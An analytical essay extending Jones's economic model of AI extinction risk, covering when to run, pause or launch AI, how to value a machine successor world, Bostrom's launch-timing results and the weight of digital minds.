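Curvature drops out only for someone with average American consumption. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, since they benefit more from extra consumption, and that richer people should be less willing. At γ = 2 and a 2% yearly risk, someone who consumes half the average would want to start if σ is above −5, while someone who consumes twice the average would want to start only if σ is above 4. If they agreed on the risk and on a σ between −5 and 4, they would still disagree about whether to turn the AI on.

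### A successor as good as we are

In the yes-or-no choice, a successor world as good as the no-AI world makes any risk acceptable, even certain extinction. Here, the two worlds are equally good at σ = 6, because without the AI people would go on living at 6 a year forever. At that value, the planner starts the AI however high the yearly risk, but later stops it.

On the first day, human and machine lives would be equally good, both valued at 6, so human extinction would involve no loss. Growth then raises the value of human life above 6, while the successor world stays at 6. After a few decades, extinction would mean losing a much richer human world. A planner who can switch the AI off compares the successor world with the human world at that time, so the successor world compares less favourably every year.

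With log utility and σ = 6, the human lead starts at zero and grows by g each year. The planner stops the AI when the lead reaches g/δ, which takes 1/δ years. The total risk of extinction is then 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whatever the growth rate or yearly risk. For example, the planner runs the AI for 100 years if the yearly risk is 1% and for 20 years if it is 5%.

At γ = 2, the planner may choose to accept more total risk when the AI is more dangerous. At σ = 6, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% shortens the running time only from 24 years to 18, so the chance of extinction rises from 21% to 30%. With a worthless successor, the same doubling lowers the chance of extinction from 4% to zero, because the planner no longer starts the AI.

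The planner runs the AI forever only if the successor world is better than anything growth could give people. At γ = 2, human welfare stays below 7 however long growth continues, so a successor world with σ = 7 or more is always better. Each further year of use then raises both human welfare and the chance of moving to that better world. The planner therefore never stops, which makes extinction certain. At σ = 6.9, the planner stops after 47 years. With log utility, human welfare has no upper limit, so growth eventually raises it above any fixed σ and the planner always stops.

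That last result depends heavily on σ being fixed. An AI that has run for 70 years would leave behind a much larger economy than one that has run for five, and the machines might benefit from it. Suppose the successor world is always worth half of whatever human life is worth at the time of extinction. At γ = 2 the planner then stops after about 11.5 years, only slightly later than the 10 years at a fixed σ of 3. With log utility the planner never stops, because the machines' welfare also grows without limit, and half of an unlimited gain outweighs any loss. Anyone using log utility therefore needs a view on whether the machines share in the growth, as well as on how good their lives would be at the start.

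### Ordinary growth and the passage of time

Two simplifications in Jones's model could affect the running time. The model collapses time into a single period, so T measures how intensively people use the AI, with years as a convenient unit. It also assumes that consumption never grows again if people don't use the AI.

Houlden relaxes both assumptions, letting risk and growth unfold over calendar time and consumption grow at an ordinary 2% a year once the AI is off. In the case with the largest change, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. The 37 years match Jones's formula for near-log utility (γ = 1.01), 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. In some other cases, a planner who would have run the AI for a while under the original assumptions now never turns it on. The effect is smaller when the AI brings very fast growth, because people who are already that rich gain little from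 another 2% a year.

Ordinary growth causes this entire effect. If consumption stayed flat once the AI was off, spreading growth and risk over time would not change the stopping rule. Each day the planner would still compare a slightly richer permanent future with a small chance of losing the difference in value between the two worlds, and discounting would scale both by the same amount.

Ordinary growth changes the comparison in two ways. A year of AI now adds only 8 percentage points to growth, because 2 would have come anyway. And extinction destroys a human future that was going to improve. If we write g₀ for ordinary growth and ρ for the discount rate, the stopping rule with log utility becomes

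6 + log c + g₀/ρ − σ = (g − g₀)/δ.

A 5% discount rate gives results close to Houlden's. The rule gives 16 years with log utility and a worthless successor, and the version for γ = 1.01 gives just under 15.

The successor's value can be added to this version too, and with log utility each unit of σ still adds ten years of use. At a 5% discount rate, use lasts 6 years at σ = −1, 46 years at σ = 3 and 76 years at σ = 6, each 24 years less than in the earlier version. At γ = 2, the planner now starts the AI only if σ is above about 0.6, which rules out a worthless successor. The AI runs for just under 5 years at σ = 3, down from 10, and for about 19 years at σ = 6, down from 24.

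So the starting condition now depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility, σ must be above −1.6. At γ = 2 it must be higher, because people who will get richer anyway benefit less from getting richer sooner. The discount rate no longer cancels either. At 1% a year, even the log-utility planner won't start the AI unless the successor world has positive value, because a patient planner gives more weight to the ordinary growth that extinction would destroy.

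### When the danger comes before the growth

The yearly growth and the yearly risk may not start at the same time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do, hold back the whole economy until machines can do nearly all of them. This delays the large gains, but the dangers may come sooner, since an AI that is superhuman only at writing software could already help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab.

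Applying the stopping rule day by day would then be a mistake. In the early years g is small and δ is not, so the planner would switch the AI off even if later growth would justify the wait. The planner has to compare the whole run with not starting instead.

For a cautious planner there isn't much room for delay. At γ = 2 with a worthless successor, the best possible run raises expected welfare only from 6 to 6.08. A stretch of about 16 months with a 1% yearly risk and no growth would wipe that out. With σ = 3 the planner could put up with nine such years, because each of them puts less at stake and the run that follows is worth more. With log utility and a worthless successor the limit is about 11 years. (These figures use the version in which everything arrives at once. Discounting the delayed growth would shorten them.)

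### The off switch

The model's biggest assumption may be that people can turn the AI off and be safe afterwards. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so their planner has to accept the whole future of a risky AI or none of it. In one of their scenarios, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts the AI only if that limit is below about 0.009% a year. A successor half as good as the human world would roughly double that threshold, which would still be far below the 1% in Jones's example.

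Removing the off switch from Jones's example shows how much it matters. Suppose people must run the AI forever once they start it, with 10% yearly growth, a 1% yearly risk and a 3% discount rate, where growth and risk are continuous. Extinction is certain and comes after 100 years on average. At γ = 2, the planner starts the AI only if σ is above about 3.9, whereas −4 was enough with an off switch. If the economy would grow 2% a year without the AI, σ must be above about 5.5, close to the value of American life today. With log utility, the threshold is lower, at −1.5 without that ordinary growth and about 1.2 with it.

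The successor world's value therefore matters most when people can't turn the AI off. A planner with a working off switch and γ = 2 runs the AI for only a few years if the successor world is worthless, and that world most likely never comes about. Without the switch, the successor world eventually arrives, so the decision to start the AI depends largely on whether that world is acceptable.

Turning the AI off might not make people safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that static models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if some dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce total risk by producing protective technologies sooner, or by making people rich enough to want to spend more on safety.

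Suppose that a world without the AI faces a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, that the AI removes this risk for as long as it runs, and that every kind of extinction is valued at zero. An AI with a 2% yearly risk then raises the total yearly risk by only 1.5 percentage points. The ratio of growth to added risk is therefore 6.7 rather than 5, which exceeds the value of a year of life, 6. Jones's planner, who refused this AI before, would now run it for almost seven years under log utility.

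## How long to wait before launching

People who worry about AI often want to launch it later rather than never. If safety researchers use the extra time well, the AI will be less dangerous when it arrives. But people also go without its benefits for longer, and some other disaster may strike in the meantime. The planner therefore looks for the date when another year of safety work is no longer worth the wait.

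### The launch threshold

Suppose that launching the AI today carries a one-time probability of catastrophe, P_0. Safety work cuts this probability at a steady proportional rate k, so a launch after t years carries a risk of

P(t) = P_0·e^(−kt).

Waiting costs the planner a rate h per year. This is the discount rate plus the yearly chance that something else ends civilization first and leaves nothing behind. For now, let the years before launch count for nothing in themselves. A launch after t years is then worth

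W(t) = V_A·e^(−ht)·[1 − (1 − r)·P(t)].

The subtracted term is the effective risk. Another year of waiting lowers it by about k·(1 − r)·P, but also costs a fraction h of everything in the bracket. At the best launch date the two are equal:

k·(1 − r)·P = h·[1 − (1 − r)·P].

Solving for P gives the launch threshold,

P = h / ((k + h)(1 − r)).

The planner waits while the risk is above this level and launches when it gets there, which takes

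t = (1/k)·ln[(1 − r)·P_0·(k + h)/h]

years. If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is already low enough and the planner launches at once.

The logarithm turns the factor (1 − r) into a separate term, so the successor's value shifts the launch date by ln(1 − r)/k years from the date for a worthless successor, provided both dates are in the future. The size of the shift depends on how fast safety improves, but not on the starting risk or the cost of waiting.

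With a starting risk of 20%, k = 10% and h = 1%, a planner who considers the successor world worth nothing (r = 0) launches after 7.9 years, when the risk has fallen to a threshold of 9.1%. The threshold rises to 18.2% at r = 0.5, which shortens the wait to about a year, and falls to 4.5% at r = −1, which lengthens the wait to 14.8 years. Once r reaches about 0.55, the planner accepts the full 20% and launches immediately.

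A good successor can therefore shorten the planner's wait by at most 7.9 years here, while a bad one can lengthen it by any number of years. Each additional year requires a much worse successor. At r = −9, the wait is 31 years.

### Fast and slow safety progress

The next table keeps the 20% starting risk and the 1% loss from waiting, and varies the rate of safety progress. The delays are newly calculated from the formula above.

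| Safety progress k | r = −9 | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | Immediate launch from r of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 90 years | 9.1 years | none | none | none | −0.67 |
| 5% | 50 years | 17.5 years | 3.6 years | none | none | 0.17 |
| 10% | 31 years | 14.8 years | 7.9 years | 1.0 year | none | 0.55 |
| 50% | 9.2 years | 6.0 years | 4.6 years | 3.3 years | 2 weeks | 0.90 |
| 100% | 5.3 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 8 months | 0.95 |

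(The rates compound continuously, so k = 100% means that the risk falls by 63% in a year.)

When safety work reduces risk quickly, the value assigned to the successor world hardly affects the launch date. A planner with r = 0.5 tolerates twice as much risk as a planner with r = 0, but at k = 100% the risk halves in about eight months, so the first planner launches only about eight months earlier. At k = 10%, the gap is almost seven years.

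When safety work progresses slowly (k = 2%), the planner launches immediately even if the successor world is worthless, because another year of work would remove only 0.4 percentage points of risk while the delay would lose 0.8% of V_A. A better successor can't make the launch any earlier, but a bad one can delay it. At r = −9, launching today would be worse than having no world at all, so the planner waits 90 years. If safety work made no progress, this planner would never launch.

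### When the years before launch count

People have lives worth living while they wait. Suppose that these lives have a constant yearly value, adding up to V_0 if the AI never comes. Repeating the derivation gives a launch threshold of

P = δ*·h/(k + h),

where δ* is the risk cutoff from the yes-or-no choice. A planner who can wait is pickier than one who has to decide now or never, and with k = 10% and h = 1% will accept only an eleventh of the risk. The earlier formula is the special case in which V_0 is zero.

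If the no-AI world is worth half as much as the aligned-AI world, the threshold for a worthless successor falls from 9.1% to 4.5% and the wait rises from 7.9 years to 14.8. Raising the successor's value to r = 0.5 shortens the wait by 6.9 years, back to 7.9, because r still enters the formula in the same place.

The wait is much longer with Jones's numbers. With γ = 2, AI-driven growth of 10%, an effective discount rate of 2% and ordinary growth of 2% until launch, a planner who starts with a 20% risk and k = 10% waits about 31 years if the successor is worthless and 23 years if r = 0.5. The gap is wider than 6.9 years because each year of ordinary growth leaves the AI less to add. This keeps lowering the threshold during the wait, so the risk takes longer to fall to it.

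### Bostrom's timing for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed published treatment of when to launch. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die if medicine stays as it is.

In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch stops ageing and holds death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x)·1400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If the AI adds only 20 years of life, the threshold drops to 33%. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom objects to a reader calling the 97% "acceptable",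 since the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises and leaves out much else that matters.

Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. The resulting formula has the same form as the threshold above, with h = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because that is the chance of an existing person dying before the launch. In the basic model without discounting, a starting risk of 50% gives these delays:

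| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

The longest waits come from a high starting risk combined with slow progress. At a 99% starting risk and a 1% yearly improvement, the best delay is 35.5 years. (For a 95% risk at the same pace, the published table has 14.3 years, but a commenter who reran the model found 31.4, and the paper's formula agrees with the commenter.)

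Several refinements change the dates but not this pattern. A 3% discount rate lengthens the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life now count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 8.4. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting can instead shorten the delay, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

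Bostrom bases his practical advice on a version of his model in which safety progress is uneven. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can probe it and use it to help with the work, so progress is very fast for a few months, fairly fast for another year and slow after that. At Bostrom's illustrative rates, the first 1.3 years with the finished system cut the risk by nearly half. A pause of 1.3 years is therefore best in many of the scenarios, although very high starting risks sometimes justify a pause of about six years.

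If the planner can also speed up development, it is often better to do so and reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom describes this combination of speeding up and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if superintelligence would otherwise take 20 years and the starting risk is 20%, the planner rushes through all 20 years of development and then pauses for 1.3 years.

Bostrom adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, so the planner launches early after a run of passes and waits after failures. Bostrom also warns that a real pause could go wrong by pushing the work into secret programmes or by becoming a permanent ban, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

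A successor world adds no value in these models because Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which excludes later AI systems. He also sets aside "digital minds with moral status" as one of several "arcane" considerations, along with aliens and infinite ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future helped found longtermism.

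A successor ratio would change the basic results only by rescaling the risk. A planner who faces a 50% risk and thinks r = 0.6 has an effective risk of 20%, and so would wait as long as one whose starting risk is 20%. If safety improves by 10% a year, that delay is eight months instead of the 9.4 years for a 50% risk. At r = −0.6, the effective risk is 80% and the delay is 13.8 years.

With uneven progress, the same change in r may do almost nothing. If the finished system is available today, the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% and, in one of Bostrom's two scenarios of this kind, 1.3 years for a risk of 50% as well. Two planners who disagree sharply about the successor's value could then agree on the pause, because both want the fast early gains and neither wants to wait for the slow later ones. (This is approximate, because Bostrom's planner in these scenarios is averse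 to risk.)

### Counting later generations

A planner who gives weight to future AI systems will presumably give weight to future humans too, and so loses much less by waiting. When one person dies and another is born, the newborn can still benefit from a later launch. h therefore no longer includes the 2.5% yearly death rate, only discounting and the chance of losing civilization altogether.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that, with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay for existing people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years.

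Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021) that suits this longer view. Binder weighs the dangers that build up while humanity waits against the one-off danger of the launch. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the probability that the launch goes well, 1 − P, has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers. If that probability is rising by 0.5% a year and the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, humanity should keep waiting.

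The successor ratio r is the value of a failed launch as a fraction of a successful one, so the term 1 − P in this rule becomes 1 − (1 − r)·P. If risk falls exponentially, this gives the launch threshold derived above, with h equal to the background hazard alone.

At a background hazard of 0.1% a year and k = 10%, a planner who considers the successor worthless (r = 0) waits until the risk falls to about 1%. Starting from a 20% risk, that takes 30 years. The wait is 23 years at r = 0.5 and 37 years at r = −1. The planner launches immediately only if r is at least 0.95, so assigning some value to the machines' world is far from enough for a patient planner to do so.

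The usual longtermist argument for delay is that the harm that waiting does to people alive today is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out this argument and then disputes it. In this model, the argument corresponds to a very small h and an r well below 1.

A negative r can also stop Binder's planner from launching once further safety work can't reduce the risk. If the successor world is worthless (r = 0), the planner launches at that point even if the AI is extremely dangerous, because the background hazard will eventually kill everyone anyway and launching gives some chance of success. But with a 95% risk and r = −0.1, the effective risk is 104.5%, so the planner would rather let humanity die out from other causes.

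### Pausing an AI with a yearly risk

In the models above, all the danger comes at launch. Houlden adds a pause to Jones's other model, in which the AI carries a yearly risk and people can switch it off. Ordinary growth of 2% continues during the pause. After it, the planner chooses how long to run the AI.

Houlden first considers a six-month pause for an AI that delivers 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The planner always runs the AI for longer afterwards because it is safer, but gains overall only when utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by up to about 0.4% in the cases where the planner loses.

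Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls exponentially during the pause. The published results include a 5-year pause, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27%. In the original table of results, the recommended pause for planners with more curved utility was zero.

That table is unreliable. In August 2025 Houlden added a note about an error in the code behind it. The code searched for the best pause only locally, so it could settle on a length that beat slightly shorter or longer pauses but not much longer ones. Houlden left the table unchanged and linked to new code, which does find worthwhile pauses for some settings. The note concerns only the optimal pauses, not the six-month results.

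A new calculation suggests that waiting can still be worthwhile when utility is curved. It uses γ = 2, a 2% discount rate, 30% growth and a yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls at a rate of 10% a year during the pause. If the successor is worthless, the best pause lasts about 15 years and raises welfare by about 1% over starting immediately. The planner then runs the AI for roughly six years, at a total risk of 1.4%. If the successor flow value σ is 3, half the value of American life today, the best pause is about seven years.

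### Other dangers during the wait

In the timing model, AI takeover leaves a successor world worth r, while the background hazard leaves nothing, as an asteroid that sterilized the planet would. When r is positive, takeover is the lesser loss. At r = 0.9, a planner would rather face a 9% chance of takeover than a 1% chance of the asteroid, although humans die out in both catastrophes. At r = −1, takeover is twice as bad as the asteroid, and the planner would accept a good deal of asteroid risk to avoid it.

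A positive r strengthens an old argument for hurrying. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model, based on a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, in which faster AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. This is because an AI that turned out well would help prevent the other risks and shorten the time the world is exposed to them. If r is positive, the added AI risk counts for less against the risks that faster AI removes.

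However, some dangers of waiting leave a civilization behind too. If another species would eventually replace us after an asteroid, as Forethought thinks more likely than not, the asteroid also costs less than everything. Let b be the part of h that comes from such dangers, and s the value of what they leave behind, as a fraction of V_A. The launch threshold becomes

P = (h − b·s) / ((k + h)(1 − r)).

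A higher s makes waiting less costly and so lowers the risk at which the planner launches.

The most important case may be a rival developer. Suppose the only danger of waiting is that someone less careful launches first, and a takeover by their AI would leave the same kind of successor world as a takeover by ours. With no discounting, b = h and s = r, so the factor (1 − r) cancels. The planner launches once the risk falls to h/(k + h), which in the original example is 9.1% and takes 7.9 years to reach. The launch date is the same for any r below 1, because launching and waiting both risk the same outcome.

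With discounting, the successor's value matters again, but less than before. If half of the 1% loss from waiting comes from the rival and half from discounting, a planner with r = 0.5 waits 3.8 years, compared with only one year if the background danger were an asteroid.

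## Population size and discounting

At γ = 2, a year of human life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, which is why so many of the cutoffs so far have been low. But this ceiling applies to each life, and the models don't limit the number of lives. Ten times as many people, each as well off as before, make total welfare ten times as large. If AI leads to enormous numbers of minds, their number can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and the accepted risk then depends on which futures contain those minds.

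### What an extra life is worth

Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, compare growth in population with growth in consumption. They measure a country's welfare as N·u(c), the number of people times the welfare of each, and ask how fast consumption alone would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The answer is

v(c)·g_N + g_c,

where g_N is population growth, g_c is growth in consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life. They put v(c) at about 5 for the United States, so 1% more people adds as much welfare as 5% more consumption for everyone.

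Longer lives have a similar effect, because in Jones's model they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. With a yearly death rate m and a yearly extinction risk δ, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. If an AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction, a person's chance of surviving T years is unchanged.

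In the yes-or-no model, longer lives also mean more people, because the birth rate stays the same while the death rate falls. Births (b) and deaths (m) affect the model only through the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m. The 29% cutoff for halved death rates at γ = 2 would therefore be the same if AI instead left lifespans unchanged and raised the birth rate by half a percentage point, or added digital minds at that rate, provided those minds lived as well as people do.

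This doesn't depend on the population growing forever. In Jones's second example, a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who counts total welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. In the later version of the model that Houlden describes, people discount their own futures at 1% a year. A doubled lifespan is then worth only a third more than a normal one, which produces the cutoffs near 25%.

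### Letting AI raise the population

Houlden also adds population growth to the model in which people choose how long to run the AI. If the population grows at rate n while the AI is on, the planner stops when

v(c) = g/(δ − n),

so population growth comes straight off the yearly risk. With 10% economic growth, a 1% risk and half a percent of population growth, the planner runs the AI for 11 years at γ = 2, up from 4.5, and for 140 years with log utility, up from 40. (These running times are new calculations from the rule.) Once n reaches δ, the planner never stops. Houlden compares this to repeated even bets between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare. Each bet is worth taking on average, but anyone who keeps taking them ends up extinct.

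The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, makes a similar change to the yes-or-no choice. An AI that can double lifespans could presumably change the birth rate too, the post argues, especially if it makes emulations of human brains possible or if AI systems themselves count morally. Population grows by 1% a year without the AI and 2% with it, and the AI also brings infinite consumption. The post reports these limits on the acceptable risk:

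| How the model treats population | Accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Original model | 30% |
| Faster population growth, every life counted in full | 52% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% |
| A more curved function of population | 8% |

The 30% appears to be Jones's own cutoff for a singularity with halved death rates. In the 52% model, the accepted risk rises linearly with population growth, and harsimony worries that enough growth would justify "suicidal levels of risk". The post also says that at 2% growth the required chance of survival is basically zero, which doesn't fit a limit of 52%. Different discount rates could explain the mismatch. At γ = 2, a 3% discount rate gives a limit of about 54%, while a rate barely above 2% gives one close to 100%, because a population growing at 2% then has almost infinite value.

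The logarithm is meant to make the planner more careful. harsimony takes it from the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximizes the logarithm of wealth. Kelly bettors never risk everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But harsimony assigns extinction a value of zero instead of minus infinity, which removes that protection. With a true logarithm of population, no risk of extinction would be acceptable.

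Assigning extinction a utility of zero also makes the result depend on the unit used to count population. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, arguing that a constant can be added to utility freely, but this is harmless only if the same constant is added to the utility of extinction. At γ = 2 and a 3% discount rate, the log model gives a cutoff of about 53% if the unit is today's population and about 10% if it is one person. The published 36% lies between these, and it is hard to conclude much from it.

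In the most curved version, adding people to today's population has practically no value, so the required chance of survival stays at 92% whatever the AI does to population growth. The 8% risk this allows is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for infinite consumption without longer lives.

Adhami and colleagues explain why economists might resist such formulas. If extra people count for less and less, adding a thousand people whose lives are slightly worth living can lower total welfare, even though nobody else is affected. An axiom that rules this out, combined with two other mild-looking axioms and some technical conditions, implies judging a population by the sum of everyone's welfare. This leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Adhami and colleagues don't take a side,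 but they point out that judging a world by its average welfare also has odd results, since removing happy people who are below average would be an improvement.

In harsimony's models, the extra minds exist only in the good outcome. AI systems can raise the total while humans are alive, but if humans die out, the models exclude the AI systems from the sum too.

### The same trillion minds in different futures

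Suppose there are 10 billion humans and 1 trillion digital minds, each with as much welfare as a human. For simplicity, let the human population be worth 1, with or without the AI. The digital minds are then worth 100 together.

If the digital minds exist only after human extinction, V_A is 1 and V_S is 100, so the successor ratio r is 100. If they exist in both AI outcomes, V_A is 101 and r is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they exist only in the aligned-AI world, r is 0. The digital minds are equally numerous and equally happy in each case, so showing that they would have wonderful lives isn't enough to determine r. It also depends on whether people would create such minds if they survived, and whether an AI that had killed everyone would.

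A digital population equivalent to a trillion humans is not an absurd assumption. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how quickly the welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning how much they could be benefited or harmed, would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median forecasts were that it would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans five years after the first digital mind, and of a trillion humans after ten years. The average forecasts were much longer, at 89 and 498 years, even excluding people who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

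Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives smaller estimates of perhaps hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, without assuming that they feel anything.

Digital minds are still hard to count. One model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred virtual friends, and Shiller counts these as a hundred, taking the users' perspective. If the cluster contains only one subject, the welfare total could be a hundred times too high. Correcting for this in the example would cut r from 100 to 1 when the digital minds exist only after extinction, and from 0.99 to 0.5 when they exist in both outcomes.

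A planner who cares about average welfare would also get different ratios. If humans and machines are equally happy, r is 1 whether the digital minds exist only after extinction or in both outcomes, so the hundredfold advantage comes entirely from adding up welfare across lives.

### Never building AI, or building it later

The digital minds also change δ_0, the cutoff when the successor world is worthless, but its new value depends on what happens if people refuse the risky AI. If they never build any AI, they never get the digital minds, so V_0 is 1, V_A is 101, and δ_0 is 1 − 1/101, or about 99%. A planner who gives the successor world no value would then accept a 99% chance of human extinction for a 1% chance of a world with a trillion extra minds.

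But people who turn down one dangerous AI could build a safer one later. Suppose this eventually leads to the same trillion minds, and the delay reduces the value by only 1%. Then V_0 is 99% of V_A, and δ_0 drops from 99% to 1%.

| Where the digital minds exist | r | Cutoff if the alternative is never | Cutoff if the alternative is later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after extinction | 100 | any risk | any risk |
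| In both AI outcomes | 0.99 | any risk | any risk, but only just |
| Only in the aligned-AI world | 0 | 99% | 1% |

(In the top row, a later AI doesn't bring the digital minds either, because people create none while they survive.)

The cutoff in the middle row is very sensitive to how much waiting reduces the value of the future. If waiting reduces it by 1%, the later path is worth 99.99, slightly less than the successor world's 100, so the planner accepts any risk. The cutoff falls to about 50% if the reduction is 0.5%, and to about 10% if it is 0.1%.

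How much value a delay loses depends on the discount rate. At 2% a year, a six-month delay loses 1% of the value, and a 50-year delay gives a δ_0 of 63%. At 0.1% a year, it takes ten years to lose 1%, and a 50-year delay gives a δ_0 of about 5%. People who argue from the vast number of future minds usually discount very little, so a permanent ban would horrify them but a delay of a few decades should hardly bother them. The 52% in harsimony's post is based on the assumption that refusing the AI means 1% population growth forever, so it is much too high for a planner who expects another chance.

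### Super-beneficiaries

Digital minds might also gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a mind a super-beneficiary, a milder name for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster. They list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare per unit of resources. For example, copying software takes few resources, and keeping a digital mind alive might too. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind could perhaps experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

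Other routes depend on what makes a life go well. If satisfied desires matter, engineers could build minds whose desires are trivially easy to meet, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If pleasure matters, engineers might make it far more intense than evolution did. Evolution favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Designers of digital minds would not have to tie the intensity of pleasure to reproductive success.

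*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates minds that each gain more with minds that are more numerous. The objection seems fair, since easy copying doesn't make any individual better at turning resources into welfare. But the distinction doesn't affect r, which depends only on the total. Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey also doubted that individuals with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity would soon account for much of digital welfare. The median estimate of their share after ten years was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

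It is tempting to conclude that super-beneficiaries make r enormous. That follows only if a surviving humanity creates almost none of them. Suppose each unit of resources produces k times as much welfare in super-beneficiaries as in humans. The aligned-AI world gives them a share s of its resources and humans the rest, while the successor world gives them a share q and uses the remainder for things that have no welfare. If welfare is proportional to resources,

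r = q·k / (1 − s + s·k).

When k is 1,000 and the successor world devotes all its resources to super-beneficiaries, r is 1,000 if surviving humans create none. It falls to about 500 if humans devote 0.1% of their resources to them, and to about 10 if they devote 10%. For large k, r is close to q/s, the ratio of the shares of resources that the two worlds give to super-beneficiaries, so how blissful a digital mind can be hardly matters. An AI that cares mostly about other things might have a q of 1%, which would make r about 0.1 if the human-led world's share were 10%.

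Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If people could reliably bring about that split, a successor world made entirely of super-beneficiaries would have an r of 1.0001, and killing all humans would add almost nothing to total welfare.

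AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against utilitarian influence in AI companies, counters that nobody can control the outcome that precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between human survival and a vast population of happy AIs would probably choose the AIs. The arithmetic supports part of this worry, because when r is near 1, a planner who counts only total welfare has almost no reason to care whether humans survive. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say that simple utilitarianism would have us give everything to super-beneficiaries that already exist and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They offer the split partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

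AI Frontiers prefers a view it calls Eigenism, on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. In the example with a trillion digital minds in both outcomes, weighting each one at a hundredth of a human lowers r from 0.99 to 0.5, and a thousandth lowers it to 0.09. But connection may not always favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people could have closer social ties to AI assistants and colleagues than to strangers on the other side of the world.

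### When the planner stops discounting

With a fixed population, a planner who discounts less becomes more cautious. Jones's cutoff for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives is

δ_0 = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·g_0/d),

where v is the value of a year of life today, g_0 is ordinary growth and d is the effective discount rate. As d goes to zero, so does the cutoff. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the utility ceiling eventually, and a planner who doesn't discount is happy to wait for it. A singularity then adds only a finite gain, while extinction destroys an endless future.

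The result reverses if AI also lengthens lives. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves it. The lower death rate makes the effective discount rate 0.05% in the aligned-AI world, compared with 0.55% in the no-AI world, so a constant stream of welfare is worth eleven times as much with the AI as without it.

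The 91% cutoff is also for developing AI rather than never developing it. If the no-AI world halved its death rate after 50 years, the cutoff would fall to about 22%.

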